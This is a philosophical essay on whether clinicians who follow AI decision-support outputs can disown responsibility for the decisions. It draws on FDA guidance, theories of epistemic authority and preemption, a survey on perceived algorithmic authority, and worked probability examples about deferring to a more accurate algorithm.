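# The epistemic authority of algorithms and why clinicians may disown AI-assisted decisions

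## Assistive systems and what it means to be responsible for a decision

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals decide about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It ranges from warnings about drug interactions to programs that use machine learning to analyse scans, and its makers generally leave the final decision to a clinician. Ethicists and psychologists have asked what happens to that clinician's responsibility when she believes the software is more likely to be right than she is. She may follow its advice and later disown the decision, treating it as not hers to answer for even though she formally made it.

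In an invented case, an emergency physician sees a man with chest pain and suspects a clot in his lungs. She orders a CT scan, and a program that analyses such scans finds no clot. A line at the foot of the screen reads "for decision support only". She discharges him, and he returns gravely ill with the clot she had suspected. When a colleague asks what happened, she says that the system cleared him.

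She could mean that the program was better able than she was to tell whether he had a clot, that the decision does not feel like hers, or that she is not to blame. Any one of these could be true and the others false. For example, she might still be to blame even if the program is more accurate than any emergency physician, and she might feel no responsibility while bearing a good deal of it.

### What "assistive" means

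The program in the case is an assistive system, meaning that it informs a decision that a human is formally in charge of making. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss a real example, the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London developed for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure triggered by infection. The program uses 48 features from the patient's electronic record to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour window. At the time, its developers had tried it only on past records. The clinician decides whether to give the doses, but she has handed over part of the thinking, the interpretation of the data, to a program that works from less information than she can see. Some of the fluid a patient loses never enters the electronic record, so the program could recommend more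 fluid for someone who is already visibly waterlogged.

Developers rely on this formal division of labour. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, quote an IBM consultant on Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for individual patients: "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". Smith and colleagues find this convenient for the company, since it leaves the clinician to take the blame for errors she is badly placed to catch. A hospital wants such a system because it can process more information than she can. When its output looks wrong to her, she often cannot tell whether the program has erred or has picked up something she missed.

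Habli and colleagues pose a dilemma for anyone who calls a system "only advisory". The clinician either takes the time to form her own opinion, in which case the software adds little, or accepts the advice blindly, in which case she has little control over her decision. The first half seems overstated. A second opinion can be useful even after she has formed her own, especially when the two disagree. A physician who already suspects a clot, for example, has a reason to look again when the software finds none. Still, the dilemma shows that although the clinician signs for a decision made with an "assistive" system, she may have done much or little of the judging herself.

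US regulation comes closer to that second matter, because part of it turns on whether the clinician can check the advice. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it reads the exclusion in non-binding guidance, and the current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all of four criteria:

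1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

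The fourth criterion is the independent-review test. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the algorithm was built and validated, and give enough detail about the data and clinical studies for a clinician to judge whether they fit her patients. The output should also flag missing or doubtful information in the individual case. In one FDA example, a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease can pass if it names the practice guidelines it applies and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. In another, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, although it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and its label describes its purpose and users. It fails because the clinician cannot see which items from the record the program used, whether the validation data were independent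 of the development data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

On the FDA's reading, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision also cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the agency's presentation of the new text, explains that time pressure is no longer considered under the third criterion and now counts only under the fourth. It fits better there because it limits the clinician's chance to check a recommendation without changing what the recommendation is. The rule reflects a concern about automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information even when the contrary information is correct. The FDA expects this bias to increase under time pressure, and includes in it both following wrong advice and failing to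 act because no prompt came.

The lung-clot program fails the first criterion because it analyses a CT image, so it is a device regardless of the line at the foot of the screen. The FDA gives no lung-clot example, but its examples of devices include a program that distinguishes two kinds of stroke on a scan and another that highlights abnormalities in an image. As a device, the lung-clot program is subject to FDA oversight, but it is still assistive because the physician decides about the discharge.

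The idea of independent review is still useful beyond its legal role because it raises the question of whether the clinician could have checked the program's result. She could look at the scan again or ask a radiologist to, but she probably could not retrace how the program arrived at its result. The FDA's test also concerns what the maker intends and discloses, not what clinicians do. A clinician may have all the documentation and accept every output without reading any of it. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a paper on AI and the ethics of care in Africa, describes this as human oversight that stays formally intact while it weakens in substance.

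### Kinds of responsibility

The physician can say that the system cleared the patient without denying that her decision to discharge him is part of why he went home untreated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She clearly helped cause the explosion, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame her. A person is morally responsible for an action when she is related to it in a way that makes it appropriate for others to call her to account.

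"Responsibility" can also mean a duty. Smith and colleagues distinguish prospective responsibility, such as a clinician's duty of care towards a patient, from retrospective responsibility, which is accountability for harm after failing in a duty. The physician disowns retrospective responsibility, which she can do without denying that she had a duty of care when the man came in.

Legal responsibility is liability under the rules of a particular jurisdiction. Habli and colleagues note that it can exist without moral responsibility, and moral responsibility can exist without it. Several parties can also be liable at once. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) explains that in German hospitals the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may have to answer for a poor outcome, depending on the contracts, and that a patient can sue the attending physician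 personally for malpractice. Elsewhere the employer often pays, under vicarious liability. Smith and colleagues point out that this spares the clinician the financial cost of a lawsuit but not the professional and personal harm.

A person's actual responsibility, discussed so far, can differ from what she or others believe it to be. Felt responsibility is how responsible a person considers herself for a decision or its outcome, and attributed responsibility is how responsible other people, such as patients or jurors, consider her. The physician may not feel responsible even though the man's family blame her, or she may blame herself for an error that no reasonable colleague would hold against her.

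Clinicians' remarks can slide between feeling responsible and expecting others to hold them responsible. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned AI system that would assess risk to the baby during labour. One obstetrician said that "we have to take the responsibility", which sounds like felt responsibility, or at least a professional norm that he or she accepts. Another predicted what other people would accept, saying that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay'". None of the thirteen used the system for the study, so these are attitudes they expected to have, before any output had turned out wrong.

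### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom and control. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, requires that she understood well enough what she was doing and its likely consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the usual view is that each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient.

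The same entry illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John did not know that he was starting a treadmill, and this seems to excuse him unless his ignorance is his own fault. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or paid no attention to a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance no longer excuses him. Under the common standard of reasonable foreseeability, which Smith and colleagues also adopt, John can meet the knowledge condition without having had the harm in mind, as long as a reasonable person could have foreseen it.

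The physician knows more about what she is doing than John does. She knows that she is sending home a man in whom she suspected a clot, and she knows what an untreated clot can do. But because she believed the output, she does not know that he has one. How much she is to blame therefore depends largely on whether she could reasonably have foreseen that the output might be wrong. If the program came with a warning that it misses small clots and she never read it, she is in much the same position as John with his booklet. If instead she had good evidence of its accuracy and no sign of trouble in this patient, she has a much better excuse. She can say that she decided reasonably on the evidence she had, just as she could if she had relied on a blood test. In offering that excuse, she is still treating the decision as her own.

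The clinician had no control over how the program turned the scan into a result, but she had as much control over the discharge as physicians ordinarily have. Habli and colleagues grant that clinicians meet both conditions for the final choice, but they call this choice "only half of the picture". The clinician cannot alter the program's internal process, and her workload and a growing habit of relying on automation affect what she chooses. Smith and colleagues add outside pressure. They imagine a system that a national advisory body has endorsed, the hospital has bought, the clinician's insurer expects her to use, and the patient wants her to use. These pressures make it hard to leave the system switched off, but they are weaker evidence that she could not have overruled it.

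Habli and colleagues conclude that neither clinicians nor developers nor safety engineers robustly meet the two conditions for the output itself, as opposed to the discharge. Some writers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fittingly answer. Bleher and Braun would rather treat it as responsibility diffusion, in which responsibility is spread over several agents.

### The argument for disowning the decision

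How might the physician get from "the system cleared him" to "I do not answer for this"? One way to fill in the steps, in her voice, is this:

1. The algorithm is better placed to know than I am.
2. Its verdict should therefore replace mine.
3. A decision in which its verdict replaced my judgement is not mine.
4. I answer only for decisions that are mine.

So I do not answer for this one.

This argument is a reconstruction, and few clinicians would state it in full. The physician offers one short sentence, and much of what clinicians and ethicists say about responsibility opposes the conclusion. Many of the clinicians in the study by Dlugatch and colleagues said that final responsibility should stay with them. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that most authors it covers hold physicians responsible even when they delegate clinical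 tasks to AI. Writing the argument out requires anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which step she rejects, and the steps differ greatly in kind. Premise 1 is largely a factual claim about a particular program, clinician and question. Premise 2 is about how one ought to treat a more knowledgeable source. The last two steps are about ownership and accountability, and no figure for diagnostic accuracy could establish either of them.

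The argument also needs the unstated premise that she actually let the output replace her own judgement, because premise 2 is about what *should* replace it and premise 3 applies only if the output *did*. This is plausible in the lung-clot case, since she suspected a clot and dropped the suspicion when the result came up. If she had weighed the result against the man's symptoms and then decided that he could go home, premise 3 would not apply to her.

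The argument may also equivocate on "mine". Formally, the discharge is hers, since an assistive system by definition leaves the decision with a human. In premise 3, "mine" must therefore have another sense, presumably that the decision came from her own judgement. Read this way, the premise has some plausibility. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper on how clinicians monitor their own thinking, observes that a clinician who signs a conclusion reached with several such systems takes responsibility for a process she did not wholly perform. But "mine" must then have the same sense in premise 4, and it is much less obvious that people answer only for decisions that came from their own judgement than that they answer only for decisions they made.

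Finally, one can use the argument either to justify the physician's view that the decision was not hers or to explain why she holds it. The justification requires true premises, but the explanation requires only that she believe something like them. In the explanation, perceived epistemic authority replaces premise 1; this is the belief that the program is better placed than she is to know the answer. The argument may therefore fail completely as a defence and still describe fairly accurately how she came to her view.

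## What it means to treat an algorithm as an epistemic authority

Premise 1 of the physician's argument is that the algorithm is better placed to know than she is. When a source is better placed to know than a person is, philosophers call it an epistemic authority for that person. A patient treats a cardiologist as one when he accepts her opinion about his heart murmur without being able to check it. Philosophers developed the theory around cases like this, in which both parties are people, and they disagree about how much of it applies to software.

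### Jäger's definition

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes over a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. It concerns a source A, a person S, a domain D, a time t and an epistemic goal G, such as gaining knowledge or forming true beliefs. A is a recognised epistemic authority for S if both of these conditions hold:

1. S believes, correctly, that A is able and prepared to help her reach G in D.
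2. A has this ability because it really is in a substantially better position than S, in D and at t, with respect to G.

Authority is therefore relative to a person. The lung-clot program might be an authority for an emergency physician who rarely reads CT scans on her own, but not for a radiologist who has read thousands. Lange contrasts authority with expertise, which he takes to have an absolute standard, in that an expert must know more about the domain than most people in the community. On this view, a source can be an authority for someone without being an expert.

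An algorithm's domain of authority can be much narrower than the decision it informs. The program analyses chest scans for clots, so it could have authority only over whether this scan shows one. The physician had to decide whether the man could go home, which also depended on his symptoms, other possible causes of chest pain and whether he would come back if he got worse. When she says that the system cleared him, she treats its finding of no clot as a judgment that he was fit for discharge, which is outside its domain.

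The time matters because a program can lose its advantage. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from the program's training images, the program may start to do worse, and people may not notice at first. The goal matters too, because a bare "no clot" can help the physician form a true belief about the clot but does little to help her understand why the man's chest hurts.

The word "prepared" fits people better than programs, because a person such as a cardiologist can decline to give an opinion. Anyone who applies the definition to software has to weaken this condition to mean only that the program is available to give one.

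Jäger's definition requires that the source actually be in a superior position and that the person recognize this. Objectivist accounts require only the first condition, while subjectivist accounts require only that the person believe or perceive the source to be superior. Suppose the hospital runs an outdated version of the program that misses more clots than the physician would, but she thinks it is better than she is. The program is then an authority for her on a subjectivist account but not on an objectivist one. If instead the program is excellent and she thinks it is useless, it is an authority for her only on an objectivist account. Jäger's definition excludes the program in both cases.

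Philosophers have a similar dispute about human experts. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues against the view that a person has expert authority only if the non-expert public regards her as an expert. Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, holds that expertise obviously requires being trustworthy but does not require anyone's actual trust. This seems right, since a cardiologist whom nobody in town trusts still knows more about hearts than they do. It is therefore clearer to use "epistemic authority" only for real superiority and "perceived epistemic authority" for the belief that someone or something has it. Subjectivists can use the second term for everything they now call epistemic authority.

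### Whether a program can be an authority

Objectivists disagree about what makes an authority superior. According to Lange, Alvin Goldman holds that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. These requirements would probably rule out the lung-clot program. On Rico Hauswald's functional account, as Lange summarizes it, an authority is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. A program could meet that condition without believing anything.

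Lange sides with the functional view. He points out that AI systems already give the kind of advice people seek from experts, that some make fewer errors than humans in narrow areas, and that they can detect patterns no human would find. He adds that, like human authorities, they are opaque to the people who rely on them, but this is weak support, since a fortune-teller is opaque too. He also finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject accounts that, like Goldman's, require an authority to have beliefs. But that intuition may come from seeing how people treat these systems, which is evidence only of perceived authority.

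Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that high accuracy does not make an AI system an expert whose predictions humans are obliged to rely on. They work in virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities, and hold that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems do not have. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, say this involves recognising that something is true, appreciating why its truth matters, and being able to act on it. The lung-clot program does none of these things and does not understand that a missed clot could kill the man.

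Ferrario and colleagues still conclude that AI can hold weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich. They also argue that a human who successfully appropriates an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. If the authority consists of the physician and the program together, she cannot point to it as something separate from herself. And if she read only the line with the result, she has hardly appropriated the program, so there may have been no authority at all.

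She could weaken premise 1 to the claim that the program's output is more likely to be correct than her own judgement about the clot. Ferrario and colleagues do not rule this out, since they object to what others infer from high accuracy. Their argument therefore limits what she can mean by "knows", but it does not show that she would have done better to read the scan herself.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who holds that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method she has learned to use rather than from personal access to the truth. They argue that this method looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations that hold within a particular dataset. In their view, AI should remain one of medicine's tools as long as doctors want to know why something is true as well as whether it is.

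Kerasidou and Kerasidou discuss an objection from Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. A doctor's recommendation can be as opaque as a program's output and have as little theory behind it. They reply that medicine aims to close such gaps, for instance through randomised trials. This reply only partly succeeds, because a trial can establish that lithium helps without explaining how. Their argument is also weaker for the lung-clot program than for a system that recommends treatment. Whether a clot is visible on a scan is a factual question, and a good correlation may be enough to answer it.

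A patient who cannot follow his cardiologist's reasoning can still reasonably trust her, so perhaps a clinician can trust a program whose workings he cannot follow in the same way. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that sharing a degree of opacity makes experts and AI systems both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, she also objects to describing such systems as capable of "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

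In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections to the analogy unsuccessful. In their view, AI is a new kind of case because it can be a scientific instrument and an expert at once. Duede (2022) had already observed in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that AI shares characteristics with both.

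Majszak and Sartori have a point in separating authority from expertise, as Keren (2025) also does in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*. But the worry about blind trust remains, because a colleague's opacity differs from a program's. The systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* describes how doctors who disagree learn to explain their reasoning to one another and may find each other's errors by doing so. For example, a physician who doubts a radiologist can call him and ask whether he looked at the smaller vessels, and his answer may change her mind. According to some of the work covered in the review, an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to a physician.

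The explanation of how the physician came to disown her decision requires only that she saw the program as an authority, so it does not depend on settling these disputes. Even if Ferrario and colleagues are right about expertise and Boisseau is right about the analogy, she could still let the program settle the question and afterwards treat the decision as the program's. If the program really was an authority but she did not believe it was one, she would not have had this reason to hand the question over.

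Lange also gives a reason to expect the belief to go beyond what the facts support. A good track record combined with opacity can make a system look infallible, and users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. The system also shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that might reveal a human adviser's uncertainty. The physician may have assumed that the program had accounted for whatever made her suspect a clot, when it had only the scan.

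### Accuracy, trust and automation bias

A program's measured accuracy is its average performance on a set of test cases. It can support the claim that the program has authority, but the clinician is asking about one patient. Suppose 1,000 people have lung clots, mostly in large vessels, and a program and a human reader each look at all the scans.

| Location of the clot | Patients | Program finds | Human reader finds |
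|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessel | 950 | 931 (98%) | 855 (90%) |
| Small vessel | 50 | 20 (40%) | 45 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 951 (95%) | 900 (90%) |

The program is better overall but misses most small clots. If something about the man points to a small clot, the human reader is the better source for him, and the 95% gives the physician no reason to think otherwise. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, asks whether a system's probability counts as knowledge "for this decision, in this patient, under these conditions". The case also fits Lange's conditions for withholding deference, which include a question outside the system's validated domain and evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

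The physician needs a definite reason to think her patient is unusual before she overrules the program. Every patient is unusual in some way, and a clinician who overruled the program whenever a case felt different would lose most of the benefit of its better average performance.

Whether a program does better than clinicians, even on average, is a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. Kerasidou and Kerasidou cite reports that claims of AI outperforming clinicians are overstated. They also mention that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments and technologies for the English health service, recently approved a skin cancer detection system that can operate autonomously. Premise 1 may therefore be true of some programs and false of others, and a clinician's belief in it may not depend on whether it is true.

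Trusting an algorithm also differs from treating it as an epistemic authority. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports a widely held view that relationships of trust are possible only between agents whom others can hold accountable. If so, the physician cannot trust the program, although she can still believe that it reads scans better than she does. In the everyday sense, where trusting something means being willing to rely on it, she can have either the trust or the belief without the other. She might rely on the program at night because no radiologist is in the building, even though she thinks she would do better with half an hour to look. Or she might think the program is better than she is and still ask for a second reading because a mistake would be so serious.

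Automation bias, the tendency that worries the FDA, is a way of acting on advice, while perceived authority is a belief about the source of the advice. That belief can cause the bias, but a tired clinician may show the same bias without holding it, because she reads only the result. Someone who thinks highly of a program may also still reject its advice as soon as the patient's condition contradicts it.

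The lung-clot case fits automation bias, because the physician correctly suspected a clot but gave way when the program found none. One episode cannot establish a tendency, though, and this one does not show why she gave way. If she tells her colleague "it's better at this than I am", she is describing perceived authority. But she might instead say "I had eleven people waiting", which describes pressure of work and does not involve premise 1. An experiment that counts how often clinicians follow wrong advice does not by itself distinguish these explanations.

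### A survey of algority

In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) define algority as a person's tendency to grant epistemic authority to algorithms where they might otherwise defer to human experts. To find out how far people perceive this authority, they offered an online Italian questionnaire to computer science students at the University of Milano-Bicocca and enlarged the sample by snowballing, in which respondents recruit others. They collected answers from November 2022 to May 2023 and again from November 2023 to January 2024. Of the 610 people who completed the questionnaire, over 60% were under 26.

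Respondents rated their trust in automation on five statements, such as "I can rely on the system". They also answered questions about particular situations. One asked them to suppose that an AI system was consistently more accurate than an average human expert at a high-risk task, and offered four answers:

- Humans should keep the last word and be free to disagree.
- Humans should keep the last word, but disagree only if they have solid evidence that the machine is wrong.
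- The system should replace humans in the task.
- This can never happen.

The question is useful because it specifies the algorithm's accuracy and lets respondents decide what follows from it. Someone who picks the answer about solid evidence keeps the human formally in charge but presumes the machine is right when in doubt. The emergency physician treated her program in much the same way.

Trust in automation correlated at 0.26 with accepting the replacement of experts and at 0.18 with preferring AI in criminal judgment. Squaring these coefficients suggests that trust accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in the ranked answers about experts and 3% in those about criminal judgment. Milella and Cabitza then compared people with higher and lower trust and concluded that trust had no significant influence on answers about replacing experts, where the two groups hardly differed (effect size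 0.07, p = 0.09). Trust did make a small difference to answers on a broader item about replacing humans with algorithms wherever possible.

The answers about experts are also hard to rank from less to more willingness to replace people, as a rank correlation requires, because it is not obvious where "this can never happen" belongs. For the criminal case, Milella and Cabitza asked respondents to imagine being falsely accused and to choose who should try them, with options that included a judge, an AI, and judges or jurors using an AI. When they compared the groups in pairs, trust differed significantly only between people who wanted humans assisted by AI and people who wanted humans alone. So the 0.18 is poor evidence that people who trust automation would want an AI to try them on its own.

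Correlations this weak suggest, but do not prove, that general trust in automation and readiness to hand over authority are different attitudes. Single questions measure attitudes imprecisely, which lowers correlations. The correlations also do not show whether either attitude causes the other or whether something else, such as enthusiasm for technology, causes both.

The survey results are even weaker as evidence about clinicians. The survey asked about dating, jobs, criminal trials, mortgages and driving directions, but not about medical decisions. A physician asked whether software should replace "experts" would be thinking about her own work and would know from practice what experts can do, while a young Italian who is content with the idea is thinking about other people's work. The survey also began the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed considerably since.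 Finally, Milella and Cabitza did not ask who should be held responsible for a decision, so their results concern the belief behind premise 1, not whether clinicians disown decisions.

### Displayed reasoning

A program that explains itself in ordinary language may encourage this belief more than one that only reports "no clot". In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) discuss chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that many language models generate before their final answer. This text can improve the answer, and companies often show it to users, in full or in summary, as the model's reasoning. Studies they cite find that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They argue, without new data, that displayed reasoning can lead people to see a program as a superior knower, and they describe the evidence from general use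 as largely anecdotal.

Lack and colleagues argue that people defer to a program only if they believe both that it could exercise judgement and that it is better at the task. Text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence" encourages the first belief because it resembles a person thinking. That belief is not enough for deference, since humans think too and one would not ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. The paper traces the second belief to an old view of machines as precise and objective, and to years of claims that AI beats doctors. A systematic review it cites found that very few of the studies making such claims had a design that could support them.

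Lack and colleagues also expect that users will commit a fallacy of composition, inferring competence in a whole field from competence in one part of it. A person who reads chest scans well usually knows a lot of other medicine, because human skills tend to rest on general abilities. A clinician who thinks of a program in the same way may take its success at detecting pneumonia as a sign that it can also recognise rarer diseases, which its training may not have covered.

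Suppose the lung-clot program had displayed a paragraph with its result, describing how it had followed each artery and dismissed a faint shadow as an artefact. The physician might well have dropped her suspicion more readily, and might have felt that she had checked the reasoning when she had only read a plausible account of it. But displayed text can also weaken a program's authority. If the paragraph had described the man as a woman of 80, the physician would have had a reason to doubt the result that a bare "no clot" would not have given her. Lack and colleagues concede that chain-of-thought does not necessarily increase deference.

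The paper's evidence is suggestive and mostly concerns older kinds of explanation. In one study it describes, some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't". They credited the model with greater knowledge even though they had the contrary facts available. The paper also reports experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model increased automation bias among lay participants, but experienced physicians better resisted the wrong advice. Neither result isolates the effect of displayed reasoning on perceived authority. To do that, researchers would have to give clinicians the same output with and without the reasoning, and ask each time whether the program or the clinician was more likely to be right about the patient.

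## Whether a clinician should defer to a more accurate algorithm

Suppose premise 1 is true, and the lung-clot program is better than the emergency physician at telling whether a patient has a clot. According to premise 2, its verdict should therefore replace hers. Philosophers call it preemption when an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. On the total evidence view, she should instead treat "no clot" as strong evidence and weigh it against the chest pain and whatever else made her suspect a clot.

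### Preemption and the track-record argument

The philosopher of law Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political authority. *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes two of his theses. According to the normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly. The preemption thesis adds that the directives then replace his reasons. For example, two neighbours who ask an arbitrator where their fence should go defeat the purpose of asking if each later weighs the ruling against his own view of the boundary.

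Linda Zagzebski applied this model to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority*. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that the book aims to show how people who value their autonomy can rationally believe something on authority. Christoph Jäger, whose definition of authority Lange adopts, summarises her thesis in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). When a person realises that an authority believes something, the rational response is to adopt the belief and replace all her earlier reasons on the question with the fact that the authority believes it. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski allows an object as well as a person to be an authority, so her thesis can be applied to a program with little change.

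The main argument for preemption is based on track records. If a source is reliably right more often than you are, you do best to adopt its answers. If you mix in your own judgement, you will sometimes depart from the source, and when you do, your answer will be worse on average. The argument does not depend on why the source is better or on whether anyone can follow its reasoning, so it applies to an opaque program as well as to a cardiologist. Lange calls the version for software AI preemptionism. He thinks it has special appeal because a program in a narrow field does not get tired or face economic pressure, although the company that sells it may face such pressure.

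Some philosophers who accept preemption doubt that Raz's theory supports it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren agrees with Zagzebski that an authority gives preemptive reasons, but thinks she overlooks important differences between authority over action and authority over belief. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) likewise concludes that Raz's arguments do not extend to belief. One difference may be that the neighbours in the fence example need an answer both will act on, even if it is slightly wrong, while the physician needs to know whether the man has a clot. Ignoring evidence about the clot helps her only if it makes her more likely to be right. Preemption in medicine therefore depends mostly on the track-record argument.

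### A duty to follow the better source

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that clinicians have a duty to defer to AI systems that know more and are more reliable than they are. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more about such scans and reads them more reliably. If an AI system surpasses the specialist in both respects, the specialist should adopt the system's verdict for the same reasons.

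Bjerring and Busch think this duty holds only if other things are equal. They say it might be overridden if clinical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system, or if patients have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Their main claim is that fulfilling the duty conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. This is because neither doctor nor patient can find out why an opaque system reached its verdict. Bjerring and Busch allow that this conflict may be a reason to give up the duty, and they do not recommend deference overall.

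Bjerring and Busch are also considering future systems, which they assume will have more of the relevant evidence than any clinician. One of their own examples suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. A program that recommended referrals for retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. In a footnote, they add that the differences between program and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient histories and notes they ordinarily use. A reviewer of their paper suggested that a clinician with less information may therefore have a stronger duty to follow the system. They set this aside because of their assumption about future systems, but it bears directly on the lung-clot case, where the program had only the scan and the physician had also examined the man.

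Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that a duty to defer would displace clinicians' epistemic authority. Hospitals want AI partly to reduce human error, and in most cases this works only if clinicians give a very reliable system's outputs more weight than their own judgement. Patients would then depend on the system more than on the doctor. Hatherley considers this a loss because patients can trust a doctor, who can care about them and has an obligation to them, but can only rely on a system. He compares this to a burglar relying on a homeowner to leave the house at her usual time.

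Hatherley's point is about the effects of deference and does not rebut the track-record argument. A patient might reasonably prefer a better answer about his lungs to a richer relationship with his doctor. The algorithm would also often displace the physician only in part. A physician who defers about a scan still knows far more than her patient about chest pain and its treatment, so he can still trust her with most of what he came for.

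### Average accuracy and disagreement

The track-record argument compares averages, but the physician needs to know who is more likely to be right when she and the algorithm disagree. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, clot and no clot. She is right in 80% of cases and the algorithm in 90%, and their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. They then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

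- Algorithm right, physician wrong: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18
- Physician right, algorithm wrong: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

The clinician and the algorithm disagree in 26% of all cases, and the algorithm is right in about 69% of those (0.18/0.26). If the clinician knows nothing else about the case, she should go with the algorithm. Always following it would make her right 90% of the time. If she instead overruled it in half of the disagreements, more or less at random, her overall accuracy would fall to 85%.

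Her own verdict is still useful. When she agrees with the algorithm, they are right about 97% of the time (0.72/0.74), but when she disagrees, the algorithm is right only 69% of the time. If she let the output replace her reasons completely, she would be 90% sure of it in both situations. The difference matters because, besides choosing between the two verdicts, she can order another test or keep the man in overnight. Suppose half of such patients have clots, and she and the algorithm are each as good at recognising a clot as at ruling one out. If she suspects a clot and the algorithm's output is "no clot", there is a 31% chance that he has one. "No clot" is still the better guess, but she would be unlikely to send him home with that much risk. If only one such patient in ten has a clot, the chance drops to about 5%, because most of her suspicions are then false alarms.

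A clinician may also know how sure she is. Suppose she is confident in half of all cases and right in 95% of them, and right in 65% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. The algorithm is right in 90% of cases in each half, and its errors are independent of hers within each half. When she is confident, the algorithm alone is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of cases, and she alone is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. The algorithm is therefore right in only 4.5/14, or about 32%, of their disagreements. When she is unsure, it is right in about 83% of them.

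By always following the algorithm, she would be right in 90% of cases. If she keeps her own verdict when she is confident and follows the algorithm otherwise, she is right in 92.5%, the average of 95% and 90%. So it can be a mistake to let a more accurate source replace one's own judgement every time. But this result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Physician right when confident | Algorithm right in those cases | Always follow the algorithm | Keep own verdict when confident |
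|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95% | 90% | 90% | 92.5% |
| She is overconfident | 85% | 90% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Both find the same cases easy | 95% | 98% | 90% | 88.5% |

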